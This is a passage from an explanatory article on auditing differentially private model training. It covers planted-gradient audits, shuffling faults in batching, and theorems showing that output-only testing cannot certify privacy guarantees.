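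Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training on Fashion-MNIST with a small network and a claimed ε of 1. The tester planted the target's gradient in one batch and a gradient pointing the opposite way in each of the other batches. The audit's lower bound on ε was 3.46 with batches of 100 but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000, so the same fault went undetected with the larger batches. When the tester could plant only the target's gradient, the bound stayed below the claimed ε in every setting tested, although the same kind of audit had come close to the proved ε for Poisson sampling.

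Only poisoning exposed this fault, and only when the tester controlled other people's gradients as well as the target's. Membership inference on an ordinary record is weaker than the attack that failed, and attribute inference on real patients would very likely have failed too.

Some programs only partly shuffle the data. When the records are too many to fit in memory, a program may shuffle them only within a small buffer. At a claimed ε of 0.1, shuffling 10,000 records in groups of 1,000 raised the lower bound on ε from 0.09 to 0.29. Other programs cut the data into batches and then shuffle the batches, so each record is always in a batch with the same other records. That raised the bound to 1.00, but only for a tester who controlled every gradient. A search of public code for ordinary, non-private training found about 290 files that batched first and 10,800 that shuffled first.

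### Why passing a test certifies nothing

The same faulty procedure passed with larger batches but failed with smaller ones, so a tester who tried only the larger batches might have approved it. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), which describes a software library for such tests, likewise warns against accepting a guarantee just because it passed a test.

More runs and more datasets might fix this. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) works out how many a tester would need. The tester can run the algorithm on any dataset as often as they like and see the output, but knows nothing else about the algorithm. They must accept an algorithm that satisfies the claimed guarantee and reject one that clearly violates it, each with a probability of at least two thirds.

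For δ = 0, no finite number of runs can show that a program satisfies the guarantee. Suppose the hospital's program publishes a patient's full record once in a trillion runs. That violates the guarantee for every finite ε, but a tester who runs the program a million times has only a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it. However many runs he plans, the program could have a rarer fault.

A positive δ makes verification possible in principle, because the tester can then ignore sufficiently rare events. But the number of runs required is still impractical. To detect that δ is too high by 1/100,000, the tester needs on the order of ten billion runs on each dataset. The required number of runs also grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, which is extremely large for a neural network.

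Gilbert and McMillan also proved that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. If some number of runs is enough to verify a guarantee, then the same number of outputs from any algorithm that clearly violates it is enough to tell some pair of neighbouring datasets apart. A strong guarantee is meant to make that very difficult, so the strongest guarantees are the hardest to verify.

These theorems are about deciding whether a guarantee holds for all datasets, so they don't conflict with audits that measure leakage on one well-chosen pair of datasets. But *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends the impossibility for δ = 0 to testers who only want to disprove a guarantee. Attacks can still find faults, but no method that uses only outputs is guaranteed to find all of them.

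Access to the code helps, but *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) cites a proof that deciding whether a given program is differentially private belongs to a class of problems for which nobody expects an efficient general method. People can still prove that particular programs are private. Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics also let developers build programs from parts whose guarantees experts have already checked, though developers may have to rewrite much of their existing software to use them.

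Developers can also make their programs easier to test. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) advises them to separate the code that adds noise from the slow code that fetches and prepares data, because a test may need millions of runs. Testing each stage separately also helps, because a fault in the first stage is less likely to show up when two stages are tested together.

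Gilbert and McMillan concluded that either the tester has to accept a weaker guarantee, which may fail on a small share of datasets as well as on rare outputs, or the owner has to reveal more about the algorithm. Even an untrusted description reduces the number of runs needed, because the tester can check the outputs against it. So for a hospital choosing private training software, an audit report can't replace seeing the proof and the code.
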